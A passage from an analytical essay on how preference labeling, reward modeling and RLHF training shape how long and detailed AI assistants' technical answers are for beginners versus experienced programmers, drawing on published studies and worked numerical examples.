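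The answers in Baluta's results differed in content as well as length. One prompt left unclear who had told the user not to come to an event. The German answers included a request for more information in all three runs, while the Spanish, Italian and Romanian ones gave advice without it. Only one prompt was technical, a request to explain neural networks to an educated non-specialist. Claude's German answer compared learning to throwing darts, its Romanian answer to tasting wine, and its French answer to estimating apartment prices. Baluta reads these as culturally resonant choices, but they might also be chance, since a model can pick a different analogy each time it answers.

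No users rated these answers. How a model answers depends on its training data and on the people who judged its answers during training, who may not resemble its users in every language. French speakers might find the French average of 266 words too long or too short, so the average doesn't show what length they prefer.

### A comparison that could separate the causes

None of these studies had programmers of equal skill but different first languages choose between a shorter and a longer technical answer. The closest results are the ratings of CodeHelp, which showed no detectable difference, and the beginners' scores on English prompts, which measured understanding rather than preference. So there is very little evidence on whether first language affects the length of technical help that equally skilled people want.

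An experiment could recruit native speakers of several languages, such as English, German, Japanese and Portuguese. Everyone would take a short test of programming skill and a test of English reading speed and technical vocabulary. The skill test is needed because years of experience are a poor measure of skill. The researchers would then compare people with similar programming scores and the same goal, such as fixing a fault before a deadline.

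Each participant would see pairs of answers to the same coding questions. In some pairs, one answer would use more words to give the same facts. In others, only one answer would define its technical terms. Participants would read some pairs in English and some in their first language, with translators keeping the content identical. Because every group would see the same answers, differences in how models write could not affect the result. Participants would choose the answer they preferred and then use one of the two, assigned at random, to repair a program.

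The possible causes predict different results:

| Possible cause | What the choices should show |
|---|---|
| Slow reading in English | Second-language readers favor the shorter answer more in English than in their first language |
| Missing vocabulary | People with low vocabulary scores favor defined terms, whatever their first language |
| Habits of explanation | Language groups still differ when everyone reads in their first language |

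A study should recruit native Portuguese speakers from both Brazil and Portugal, and native English speakers from several countries. If the Brazilians and the Portuguese differed from each other as much as they did from Germans, first language would not explain the differences.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose half of one group and 60% of another prefer the longer answer. If each person made a single choice, researchers would need about 390 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need fewer if each person made several choices, but the number wouldn't fall in proportion to the number of choices, because someone who likes short answers will tend to pick them every time.

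## Who labels technical answers, and how they judge length

Developers already collect far more choices between pairs of answers than such an experiment would need. Labelers make most of these choices about questions somebody else asked, so they have to guess how much explanation an unknown reader wants. Their training, habits and instructions all affect the guess.

### Who the labelers are

In 2022 OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on judgments from about 40 contractors. In a pool that small, a few people who prefer long answers can affect a noticeable share of the labels. Some later pools are smaller. *IndoPref* (2025), a collection of judgments on Indonesian answers, had 17 labelers. Seven studied information technology and only two worked in it. The other eight, half of them students, came from other fields.

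HelpSteer3-Preference, the collection by Wang and colleagues, drew on more than 6,400 labelers in 77 countries and regions. The labelers of its 8,857 coding pairs needed work experience in software engineering, which rules out most beginners. They also lived in different places from the people who judged general questions:

| Location | Labelers of general questions | Labelers of coding questions |
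|---|---:|---:|
| United States | 57.3% | 25.3% |
| United Kingdom | 16.9% | 3.4% |
| Canada | 10.8% | 6.8% |
| India | 2.8% | 19.9% |
| Egypt | under 0.05% | 15.4% |

The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada account for 85% of the general labelers but only about 36% of the coding labelers. Many of the coding labelers probably read English as a second language, although Wang and colleagues published locations rather than first languages. The coding questions were in English, and labelers working in other languages had to skip any question that required coding. The collection therefore can't show what a Korean programmer prefers to read in Korean.

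The coding questions came from yet another group, ChatGPT users who had volunteered their conversations to a dataset called ShareGPT by April 2023. A software engineer in Cairo may have judged two answers to a first-year student's question, with only the conversation to show what the student knew.

### How instructions can settle the question of length

Labelers don't simply pick the answer they like. Wang and colleagues gave them written guidelines that rank the reasons for preferring an answer:

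1. overall helpfulness
2. correctness and completeness
3. coherence and clarity
4. succinctness or verbosity
5. simple or complex language

Labelers also rated each answer's verbosity from 1 to 5. For a yes-or-no question, "yes" is succinct, while an answer that also restates the question and gives a reason is verbose. The extra length can come from repetition or from useful detail, so a rating of 5 isn't necessarily a criticism.

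In most cases, labelers were not supposed to let this rating affect their choice. Irrelevant detail counts against an answer's clarity, and missing information counts against its completeness. If two answers still seem tied, the guidelines tell the labeler to slightly prefer the shorter one.

This rule would probably never apply to the function that remembers names. Under the guidelines, labelers choosing between two correct answers favor the one that relevant additional explanations make clearer, and coding labelers also check for comments. The step-by-step answer has explanations and comments, so a labeler would probably choose it for its clarity before considering length. A labeler who thought the explanation irrelevant would choose the two-line fix. The guidelines don't specify whose needs determine what is relevant.

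They do describe a reader in one place. An answer can lose points if it is very hard for an average adult to understand and a more accessible answer was possible. That standard may suit questions about history better than questions the average adult doesn't ask, such as why a Python list keeps its contents between calls.

A tie-breaking rule can greatly change how often shorter answers win in a dataset. Suppose labelers judge 1,000 pairs, each with a shorter answer and a longer, more detailed one. They find 300 pairs tied and prefer the shorter answer in half of the other 700. With these same judgments, shorter answers win 65% of all pairs if the guidelines favor the shorter answer in a tie, but only 35% if they favor the more detailed one.

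Guidelines can also unintentionally draw labelers' attention to length. Of the reasons labelers gave for their choices on coding pairs, 38.0% contained a word such as "concise," "detailed" or "thorough," compared with 31.3% for general questions. Wang and colleagues think the instruction about comments probably caused the difference. Their count combines words for short and long answers, so it doesn't show which the labelers preferred.

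After the labelers finished, the researchers kept the three most similar judgments of each pair. They dropped a pair if even those three differed by more than two points on the preference scale, which runs from −3 to 3. This removes careless work, but it can also remove pairs on which competent people wanted different amounts of explanation.

### Why labelers disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the disagreements that such filters remove, using the individual judgments behind two collections of mostly general questions. HelpSteer2, a predecessor of HelpSteer3-Preference, had about 12,000 pairs of answers and roughly 1,000 labelers, all in the United States. MultiPref had about 10,000 pairs, with four judgments on each.

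Labelers disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where everyone had at most a slight preference. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one labeler who significantly preferred it.

Filtering judgments makes labelers seem to agree much more. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Zhang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.389 for HelpSteer2 with every judgment included, while Wang and colleagues report 0.878 for a filtered version. Part of the gap may come from the task, since labelers compared two answers directly for the filtered version, whereas Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences from separate scores.

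To find out why people disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes. These categories bear most directly on technical answers:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Verbosity: how much detail, explanation or how many examples to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format: paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
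| An unclear question that allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Complexity: how much the answer assumes the reader knows | 10% | 10% |

Verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in both collections. In one pair, the answers to whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Another disagreement was about complexity. The person asking had overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" and wasn't sure what it meant. One answer mentioned the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, which would help a physics student more than the person who asked.

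The researchers inferred these causes without asking the labelers. When three of the researchers independently sorted the same pairs, they agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.6. Even so, the results make it hard to attribute most disagreement to carelessness. Mokhova and colleagues found that experienced programmers also disagreed widely about code comments.

### Experts and crowdworkers judging the same answers

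MultiPref allows a rare comparison between experts and other people. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two of the four judgments on each pair came from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field, and two came from ordinary crowdworkers. Both groups judged the same pairs, so a difference between them can't come from different questions. *ResponseRank* puts the pool at 227 people, whereas Zhang and colleagues put it at 189.

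Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, used a language model to pick the more verbose answer in each pair. They then compared its picks with the labelers' choices, using a measure they call *strength*, which is the share of pairs in which a labeler chose the more verbose answer minus the share in which they chose the less verbose one. If labelers choose the more verbose answer in 65 of 100 pairs and the other in 35, the strength is 0.30.

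| Labeler | Strength for "more verbose" | Strength for "more structured formatting" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Experts (two sets of judgments) | 0.30 and 0.32 | 0.22 and 0.23 |
| Crowdworkers (two sets) | 0.37 and 0.37 | 0.25 and 0.26 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.38 | 0.29 |

Experts favored verbose answers a little less than crowdworkers did. If there were no ties, these figures would mean experts chose the more verbose answer about 65% of the time and crowdworkers about 68%. The difference is probably not due to chance in the selection of pairs. But Findeis and colleagues calculated the uncertainty by resampling judgments rather than people, so a few labelers who judged many pairs and had unusual tastes could still account for some of it.

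Experts were also slightly less inclined toward structured formatting and formal language, so they may be less swayed by style in general, or they may have noticed more errors in long answers. The longer answers may also have been better on average, which would explain why both groups favored them. The published comparison doesn't separate coding questions from the rest, and a graduate degree doesn't measure programming skill. If programmers resemble these experts, using them instead of crowdworkers would reduce the preference for long answers but not reverse it.

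### The average effect of length

People judging answers to their own questions also tend to choose longer ones. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that occasionally shows users two answers from different models and asks which they prefer. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%, though users could also call a tie. A gap of 2,000 tokens is roughly 1,500 English words, so these figures are weak evidence of how people choose between an answer of 20 words and one of 130.

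They also don't show that length caused the wins, since the models that wrote more may have written better answers. *JudgmentBench* (2026) came closer to testing this with legal texts. People had usually preferred the higher-quality text in a pair, but it also tended to be longer. The researchers regenerated the lower-quality text to reverse which text was longer, and collected 300 new comparisons. They estimate that about 66% of the better text's original advantage over chance was associated with length. For example, if the better text had won 80% of the time, about 20 of the 30 percentage points above chance would be associated with length. The estimate assumes that extra length helps the better text as much as being shorter hurts it.

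#### What style control removes

Companies that rank language models use a statistical correction called *style control* to keep a model from winning just by writing more. It builds on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength, β, and predicts that model 1 beats model 2 with probability σ(β₁ − β₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Two equally strong models each have a 50% chance of winning.

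Style control adds a term for length, which makes the probability σ(β₁ − β₂ + γd), where *d* is the difference in length between the answers and γ is how much length helps. The calculation finds the values of β and γ that best fit all the recorded choices. If a model wins mainly when its answers are longer, γ accounts for much of its success and its β falls.

In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang applied this to a public website where visitors compare models. They divided the difference in length by the total length of the two answers, so 20 extra tokens count for more beside a 20-token answer than beside a 500-token one. Length had a larger effect than headings, lists or bold text. In Showdown, controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Flash, which often wrote long answers, from fifth place to tenth.

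The correction produces one value of γ for everybody. Suppose two models are equally good, but one always writes longer answers, and beginners and experienced programmers cast the same number of votes. These two invented populations would give the same result:

| | Beginners choosing the longer answer | Experienced programmers choosing it | All votes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everyone leans slightly toward length | 60% | 60% | 60% |
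| The groups want different things | 80% | 40% | 60% |

In both cases, style control would attribute the 60% to length and rank the models as equal. That ranking is right, but it doesn't show that most experienced programmers in the second population want the shorter answer. Fitting a separate γ for each group would show this, if someone had recorded who cast each vote.

Scale AI recorded users' education but reported only the overall effect of length. It reported that 88.6% of users had a college degree, which seems too high because the figure includes the 32.0% in the "college" category, defined as people currently enrolled in a college or university program. Education would also be a poor guide to programming skill, and only 12.4% of the questions were about coding. Individual preferences are even harder to infer, because about 60% of users made three comparisons or fewer.

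Style control can also treat part of a real improvement as a matter of style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang give the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps may make an answer both longer and better.

### Why a longer answer can seem more correct

A labeler may choose a long answer because its explanation is useful, or because its length makes it look correct. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) separated these two reasons in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They had language models answer multiple-choice and trivia questions, then explain their answers at three lengths and with three levels of expressed certainty. The 179 participants in this experiment estimated how likely each answer was to be correct.

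Each answer was fixed before the model wrote its explanation, so a longer explanation couldn't make the answer more accurate. Longer explanations still made people more confident in the answers, but not better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Most participants lacked specialist knowledge of the multiple-choice subjects, so they had to rely mostly on the explanation. Software engineers who label code can often run it, so the effect may be weaker for them, at least when the code is short enough to test. All the participants were native English speakers in the United States, so the experiment doesn't show whether second-language readers respond to length in the same way.

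Showdown's users may have relied on a similar cue, the time an answer took to load. They tended to prefer slower answers, even after the analysis accounted for length and formatting. Scale AI suspects they took the wait as a sign of deeper thought, but some unmeasured quality of the slower models could also explain the preference.

In 2023, participants in a study by Kabir and colleagues overlooked many errors in ChatGPT's programming answers, and the length of the answers may also help explain why. Such errors are rarer now, but those that remain may be harder to spot.

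*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2025) compared how crowdworkers, experts and language models judged answers with deliberate faults. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short. One likely reason is that anyone can see that an answer is short, while finding an error takes knowledge or effort. Rating accuracy separately from other qualities improved the language models' judgments but did not significantly improve the crowdworkers', perhaps because a separate rating doesn't help people who can't find the errors.

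### Language models as labelers

Developers often use language models as labelers because they are faster and cheaper than people. In MultiPref, GPT-4-Turbo favored verbose answers about as much as the crowdworkers did. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2025) attributes such preferences to the amount of information in an answer, which tends to grow with length, rather than to qualities such as correctness and consistency. The paper recommends comparing answers of similar length.

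Some models also favor padding, so their preference for longer answers can't be fully explained by the extra information those answers contain. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested models on 50 pairs in which the longer answer elaborated on the shorter one without adding any facts. Three of the models tended to choose the padded version. In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer was the longer one cut to about 40% of its length. The same three models chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time, so they could also recognize when the extra length was useful.

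The size of the effect seems to depend on the subject and the task. When model judges ranked answers to medical questions in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), doubling an answer's length was associated with a ranking 1.31 places higher. In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), which tested answers about the code in software projects, model scores were lower than human scores overall but rose slightly relative to them as answers got longer. Length explained only about 3% of the variation in the gap between model and human scores.

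Attempts to remove a bias toward long answers can overcorrect. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examined reward models whose developers had chosen the training data to prevent this bias. Some of these models scored concise wrong answers higher than correct ones.

Model judges' verdicts also tend to obscure disagreement among people. Zhang and colleagues let a model judge declare ties, but it picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs that divided people, about the same as in pairs where people agreed on a winner (73%).

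#### Simulating experts

One possible solution is to ask a model to judge answers as a particular kind of person would. *WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4 choose the answers that 50 famous people would prefer. Five were experts in artificial intelligence (AI), including Yoshua Bengio and Timnit Gebru, whom the dataset groups as "AI professors."

Across all 50 people, the chosen and rejected answers were similar in length. For the AI professors, however, GPT-4 strongly favored longer answers. Tang and colleagues suspect that it relied on an assumption that professors want as much detail as possible. GPT-4 also used the word "expert" much more often in its reasons for the professors' choices than for other people's.

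The professors didn't choose any answers. The researchers checked some of GPT-4's choices against the guesses of nine volunteers, who agreed with it 78% of the time. But the volunteers judged only five people, all politicians or entertainers, so this check didn't test GPT-4's choices for the professors. Even if it had included the professors, it would have measured whether people share GPT-4's impression of them rather than what the professors want.

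The experts in MultiPref favored verbose answers slightly less than crowdworkers did, which gives some reason to doubt the simulation. The comparison is loose because the experts had graduate degrees but weren't necessarily professors, and the questions were different. Researchers could check the simulated preferences directly by showing the same pairs to real AI professors.

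## How one group's preference becomes the default answer

Whoever the labelers are, training has to combine their choices into one set of scores, usually without any record of who made each choice. A modest majority of labelers can then determine the kind of answer nearly every user gets. An invented example with two answers and two groups of programmers shows how.

### From choices to a reward

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, the same one that companies use to rank language models. It gives each answer a reward. If *d* is the long answer's reward minus the short answer's, a labeler prefers the long answer with probability

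σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Training sets *d* to the value that makes the recorded choices most probable. If the long answer wins a share *p* of the comparisons, that means maximizing p ln σ(d) + (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(d)). The slope of this expression is p − σ(d), so the maximum lies where σ(d) equals p, which gives

d = ln(p/(1 − p))

Of the two answers about the function that remembers names, suppose beginners prefer the long one with probability 0.9 and experienced programmers with probability 0.2. If 70% of the labels come from experienced programmers, the long answer wins 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41% of the comparisons. The reward gap is ln(0.41/0.59), about −0.36, so the reward model scores the short answer slightly higher.

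This gap describes neither group, since labels from beginners alone would have produced a gap of +2.20 and labels from experienced programmers alone a gap of −1.39. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) shows that a single reward model trained on several groups learns the average of their choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the labels. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls the person such a model describes a "mythical user."

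Now suppose that 65% of the people who use the finished model are beginners.

| What the model gives | Users who get the answer they prefer |
|---|---:|
| The short answer to everyone | 34.5% |
| The long answer to everyone | 65.5% |
| The long answer to beginners, the short one to experienced programmers | 86.5% |

The labels favor the short answer, which is the worst of the three options for these users.

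### From a reward to a default answer

When developers train the language model to earn high rewards, they usually subtract a penalty that grows as its answers drift away from those of the model they started with. This is the *KL penalty*, short for Kullback–Leibler, and its weight *w* sets how strongly it holds the model back. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, start from a known formula for the best trade-off between reward and penalty. For two answers it comes to

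new odds of the long answer = starting odds × exp(d/w)

where the odds are the probability of the long answer divided by that of the short one. If the starting model gives each answer half the time and *w* is 0.1, the new odds are exp(−3.64), or 0.026. The trained model gives the long answer only about 2.6% of the time, although labelers chose it 41% of the time.

The next table repeats the calculation for three sets of labelers, always with an even start.

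| Who labels | Long answer wins | Reward gap | Long answers given, w = 1 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One experienced programmer | 20% | −1.39 | 20% | 6% | 0.0001% |
| A pool with 70% experienced programmers | 41% | −0.36 | 41% | 33% | 2.6% |
| A pool that mirrors the users | 65.5% | +0.64 | 65.5% | 78% | 99.8% |

At a weight of 1, the model reproduces the labelers' proportions, and at lower weights it exaggerates them. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case *preference collapse*. They calculate that at a weight of 0.1, an answer the reward model favors by more than 70% to 30% ends up with over 99% of the probability.

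The effect may be much weaker in real training than in these figures, because developers can end it early. Reward models also tend to overfit, so the gaps they learn may already be wrong. Xiao and colleagues point out that adjusting the penalty weight can partly correct for this.

The result also depends on how often the starting model gives the long answer. If it does so 90% of the time, the same labels and a weight of 0.1 bring that down to 19%. If it starts at 99%, the share falls only to 72%, so a strong enough tendency from earlier training can outweigh the labels. When Xiao and colleagues compared pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, the starting model usually gave one of the two nearly all the probability. They suspect that length was the reason, because the probability of a text shrinks with every token. This applies to comparisons between individual texts. A model can give every long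 text a tiny probability and still write long answers most of the time, because there are so many possible long texts.

Exaggerating a majority preference can suit more users than reproducing it in proportion. If the labelers mirror the users, always giving the long answer suits 65.5% of users. Choosing between the two answers at random in the labelers' proportions would suit only about 55%, because many people would get the wrong one by chance. Xiao and colleagues designed a training method that reproduces the proportions. This makes sense for questions of opinion, where a model that gives only the majority view misrepresents everyone else, but it makes less sense for length. Exaggeration does the most harm when most labelers prefer a different length from most users.

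### One labeler, a skewed pool and a representative pool

Relying on one labeler is risky. In the table, the experienced programmer is assumed to choose the long answer one time in five, but a labeler with a firm preference would choose the same answer every time. No finite reward gap fits such labels, so the gap would keep growing until something else in the training limited it.

Suppose 65.5% of users always prefer the long answer and the rest always prefer the short one. If one randomly chosen user labels the training data, there is a 34.5% chance that the model will be trained toward the minority's preference. With a majority vote of 17 labelers, the size of the Indonesian pool, the risk is about 9%, and with 101 labelers it is below 0.1%. Collecting more labels from the same person would not reduce the risk.

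When a pool has too many experienced programmers, adding more labelers in the same mix doesn't help either, because it only makes the 41% estimate more precise. Developers would have to recruit more beginners or give beginners' labels more weight. Weighting each beginner's label by about 2.2 and each experienced programmer's by 0.5 would raise the long answer's share from 41% to 65.5%. But developers can reweight the labels only if they know which ones came from beginners.

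*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) takes the recruiting approach, comparing training on a full pool of raters with training on a demographically representative panel. The experiment uses PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes information about the raters, which is rare in public preference datasets. But a panel that matched the population in age and education could still contain too few people who are new to programming.

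A representative pool of labelers picks the answer most users prefer, but 34.5% of users still get the one they like less. Four-fifths of these are experienced programmers who wanted the short answer. More or better labels can't help them as long as everyone gets the same answer and there are only these two to choose from. They need either a separate answer or a third one that suits both groups, such as the fix followed by an explanation that readers can skip.

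### What votes leave out

A vote records which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Suppose the long answer saves a beginner ten minutes but takes an extra minute of an experienced programmer's time. In the pool that votes against it, where 30% are beginners, the long answer still saves an average of 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 1 = 2.3 minutes per person. It saves time overall whenever more than 9% of readers are beginners, but wins the vote only when more than 43% of labelers are. If the share of beginners is between those two figures, a pool that perfectly represents the readers will choose the short answer even though the long one would save them time overall.

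*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a similar case. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. The majority gains a little, while some low-income students miss information they need to afford college.

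Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a labeler's choice but is not part of the reward model's input, such as the customer's income in this example or a labeler's programming experience. They prove that a reward model trained on such data ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a rule from voting theory. If labelers see every pair equally often, an answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other answers.

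When people compare only two answers, the majority's choice wins, but with more than two, the result also depends on which other answers are included. Suppose 70 experienced programmers and 30 beginners compare four drafts: a short fix, a good explanation, and two padded versions of that explanation. The experienced programmers rank the short fix first, then the good explanation, then the padded versions. The beginners rank the good explanation first, then the padded versions, then the short fix.

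The short fix beats each other draft 70% of the time. The good explanation beats the short fix only 30% of the time but beats both padded drafts every time, for an average of 77%. The reward model therefore scores the explanation highest, although 70% of the labelers prefer the short fix. If the developers had left out one padded draft, the short fix would have led by 70% to 65%. The default answer can therefore depend on which drafts the labelers see as well as on who the labelers are.

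Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the ranking still matches average benefit if hidden context only adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every answer. In the programming example, experience changes which answer is better, so that result doesn't apply. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

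Knowing which group each labeler belongs to would help somewhat. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best single model for several types of user maximizes the average of their rewards, and that even a little information about labelers can improve training. In the example, the average is 0.3 × 2.20 + 0.7 × (−1.39) = −0.31, compared with −0.36 when the reward model pools the votes, so the short answer still wins. These rewards reflect how consistently each group chooses an answer, which can be high even if the answer saves each person only a minute.

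Directly recording how much an answer matters to each person, for example by asking how many minutes it saved, would create other problems. People may guess badly or exaggerate to get their way, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

#### How much benefit can be lost

Gölz and colleagues calculated how far a trained model can fall short of the best achievable average benefit. Suppose a person who would get the full benefit from one answer and none from the other picks the better answer 90% of the time. By their formula, no method that collects one choice per person can then guarantee more than about 73% of that best average. Standard training from human feedback can do far worse in some constructed cases.

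In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace those severe losses to a mismatch between the answers labelers compare and the answers the starting model writes. If the two match, standard training with capped rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. This is a good reason not to blame every bad default on differences between users. But the result concerns the average over all users, so a group could still do badly even when the average is good.

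### Experiments with mixed groups

Researchers have tested these ideas by training models on mixed data from groups with known preferences. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, GPT-4 simulated two groups of labelers. One group wanted answers that an elementary school student could understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could. When the groups were the same size, the reward model agreed with each group's choices about two-thirds of the time. When one group was twice as large, agreement with the smaller group fell to 49%. When it was ten times as large, agreement was 42% with the smaller group and 72% with the larger.

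The researchers then trained a language model, Tulu2-7B, on these rewards and had GPT-4 judge how often each group would prefer the new answers to the original model's. They did the same for two groups, one that wanted concise answers and one that wanted very informative ones.

| What the group wanted | Win rate, equal groups | Win rate, ten to one |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answers for an elementary school student | 56% | 55% |
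| Answers for a PhD student | 52% | 45% |
| Concise answers | 54% | 54% |
| Very informative answers | 54% | 46% |

Training made the answers slightly worse for the outnumbered groups. With only 50 test questions, a difference of eight points could be chance, but it happened in both pairs. The groups were also more uniform than real beginners or experts, because their preferences came from one-sentence instructions to GPT-4.

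A smaller test in the same paper, using movie reviews, shows that a majority can override a minority's preference about length even when the majority has no length preference of its own. Four-fifths of the training data favored a positive tone and one-fifth favored brevity. The trained model wrote very positive text that didn't reflect the preference for brevity.

Protecting a minority doesn't have to hurt the majority if the two groups want some of the same things. In *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), the majority wanted only brevity, while the minority wanted brevity and a positive tone. A training method meant to help the minority also raised the majority's average score at every mixture tested. The beginners and experienced programmers in the invented example want opposite things, so one answer can't satisfy both in this way.

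Experiments with real people's ratings are rarer. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The researchers turned each person's ratings into a single choice between two coffees, then used Nash learning from human feedback to learn from these choices how often to serve each coffee. This alternative to standard training looks for a mix of servings that no other mix would beat in a vote.

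The learned mix was better for the whole population than serving the four coffees equally often, but worse for several groups. For the worst-off group, the best mix would have given 28% more benefit than the learned one, but only 12% more than equal servings. As the researchers let the learned mix move further from equal servings, the whole population did better, but women, people aged 45 or over and people who rated their coffee expertise as low did worse.

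Brodkey and colleagues selected those three groups because their preferences conflicted with the population's. The result therefore shows what training can do when groups disagree, but not how often they disagree. Choosing a coffee is also much simpler than choosing between two explanations.

Their other study is closer to technical answers but used no human raters. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing people with different backgrounds and tastes. Half of these personas were very technical and half were not. Across pairs of answers, the pooled ratings correlated strongly with those of the technical half (0.78) and hardly at all with those of the nontechnical half (−0.12). The halves were about equal in size, so the technical personas' ratings must have varied more from answer to answer. When developers average ratings instead of counting votes, a group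 whose ratings vary more can have more influence than another group of the same size.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) keeps the prompts fixed and varies, in eleven steps, how often each of two groups supplies the preferred answer. The groups differ in political party, education or religion. The same design would suit programming questions well. If the two groups were beginners and experienced programmers, it could show at what mixture the default answer switches from one group's preference to the other's, and how suddenly.

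### Could one group's preference become entrenched?

The worry that one group's preference will become everyone's default, and stay there, depends on six premises:

1. Groups of readers prefer different answers.
2. Labelers don't mirror users.
3. The labels don't include who made them.
4. The prompt doesn't reveal who is reading.
5. Training amplifies the majority's preference.
6. Users don't correct the default.

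The weakest assumption is that groups differ, at least by as much as in the invented example. In the MultiPref data, experts chose the more verbose answer about 65% of the time and crowdworkers about 68%. If a model starts out equally likely to give either answer and the penalty weight is 0.1, training it on either group's labels would make it give the longer answer more than 99% of the time. Swapping one group for the other, or giving each group its own favorite, would change almost nothing. The third or so of each group who wanted less would lose out, and better representation of groups wouldn't help them.

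Labelers differ from users in some ways. The coding labelers of HelpSteer3-Preference needed work experience in software engineering, whereas students and other beginners also ask chatbots for programming help. This doesn't show whether the default answer will be too long or too short for users, because experienced labelers may choose a full explanation if they think the person asking needs it. Since labelers of most kinds tend to favor longer answers, the default may more often disappoint readers who wanted a two-line fix.

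Labels in public data usually don't include who made them, and nobody can work this out from anonymous pairs. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that comparisons of two answers can't reveal hidden types of labeler, and that rankings of three or more are necessary. Developers who can link all of one person's choices have much more information. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, an algorithm sorted the simulated labelers into the correct groups from their choices, without data on who belonged to which group.

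Prompts often reveal something about the reader. Someone who asks why a function "remembers" names probably knows less than someone who asks where Python stores a mutable default. A reward model scores each answer together with its question, so it can learn to favor explanation for the first person and brevity for the second. *MiCRo* (2025) does this by combining several Bradley–Terry models, with weights that depend on the prompt.

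But this works only if the labels vary with the wording of the question. They naturally do when people judge answers to their own questions, but hired labelers have to choose on the asker's behalf. If experienced labelers pick the answers they would want themselves, their labels will be unrelated to whether the question is phrased like a beginner's.

Wording is also an imperfect clue. Suppose it identifies the right group 80% of the time, and the model gives the long answer to people who sound like beginners and the short one to everyone else. About 72% of users would then get the answer they prefer. That is more than the 65.5% with the best single default, but well below the 86.5% with perfect matching.

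There is better evidence that training amplifies a majority's preference, though the size of the effect depends on the penalty, the starting model and when training stops. Training also does not always favor the labelers' majority, as the padded drafts showed.

Finally, some users can correct a default much more easily than others. An experienced programmer who gets a long answer can skim to the code or ask for less, but a beginner who gets a two-line fix may not realize that anything is missing.

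Suppose that half of the experienced programmers who get the answer they like less ask for a different one, and a fifth of the beginners do. After these corrections, a short default would suit about 50% of users and a long one about 81%. The correction rates are invented, but as long as beginners correct the default less often, a default that is too short will do more lasting harm than one that is too long.

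Corrections change the default only if they reach the next round of training. If people who dislike short answers switch to another assistant, the remaining users' feedback will make short answers look more popular than they are. Developers may also use a model trained on the choices of one group of labelers to label data for its successor, which then inherits that group's preference even if none of those labelers still work for the company.

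## Fitting the answer to the person asking

Any single default gives some readers too much explanation and others too little. Developers can instead fit the answer to the reader, using methods that require different amounts of information about that reader. A method that uses no such information avoids wrong assumptions about readers, but they have to work out for themselves what they need.

### A short answer with more on request

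The simplest method needs only the question. The model gives the fix first and offers details that the reader can open. For the function that remembers names, the answer might look like this:

> Use `names=None` and create the list inside the function. Python makes a default list only once, so calls that don't pass a list all share it.
>
> *More: Does this happen with dictionaries? | What if the caller passes a list?*

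An experienced programmer can stop after the first sentence. The second explains the cause, so even readers who don't open anything will see it. Unlike "let me know if you want more detail", the two questions at the end mention specific things a beginner might not think to ask about.

Researchers have built similar tools for other kinds of text. One of them, Qlarify, lets readers of scientific papers expand an abstract step by step. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) cites Qlarify and evaluates how well language models' answers support this kind of interaction.

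Giving a short answer with the details behind links fails when people don't open the details they need. Some beginners may need the explanation in the answer itself, just as the schoolchildren in Yeung and colleagues' experiment did better with definitions next to the words. The short answer also has to include anything the reader must know before acting, such as a warning that a fix deletes data.

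### Settings for length and teaching

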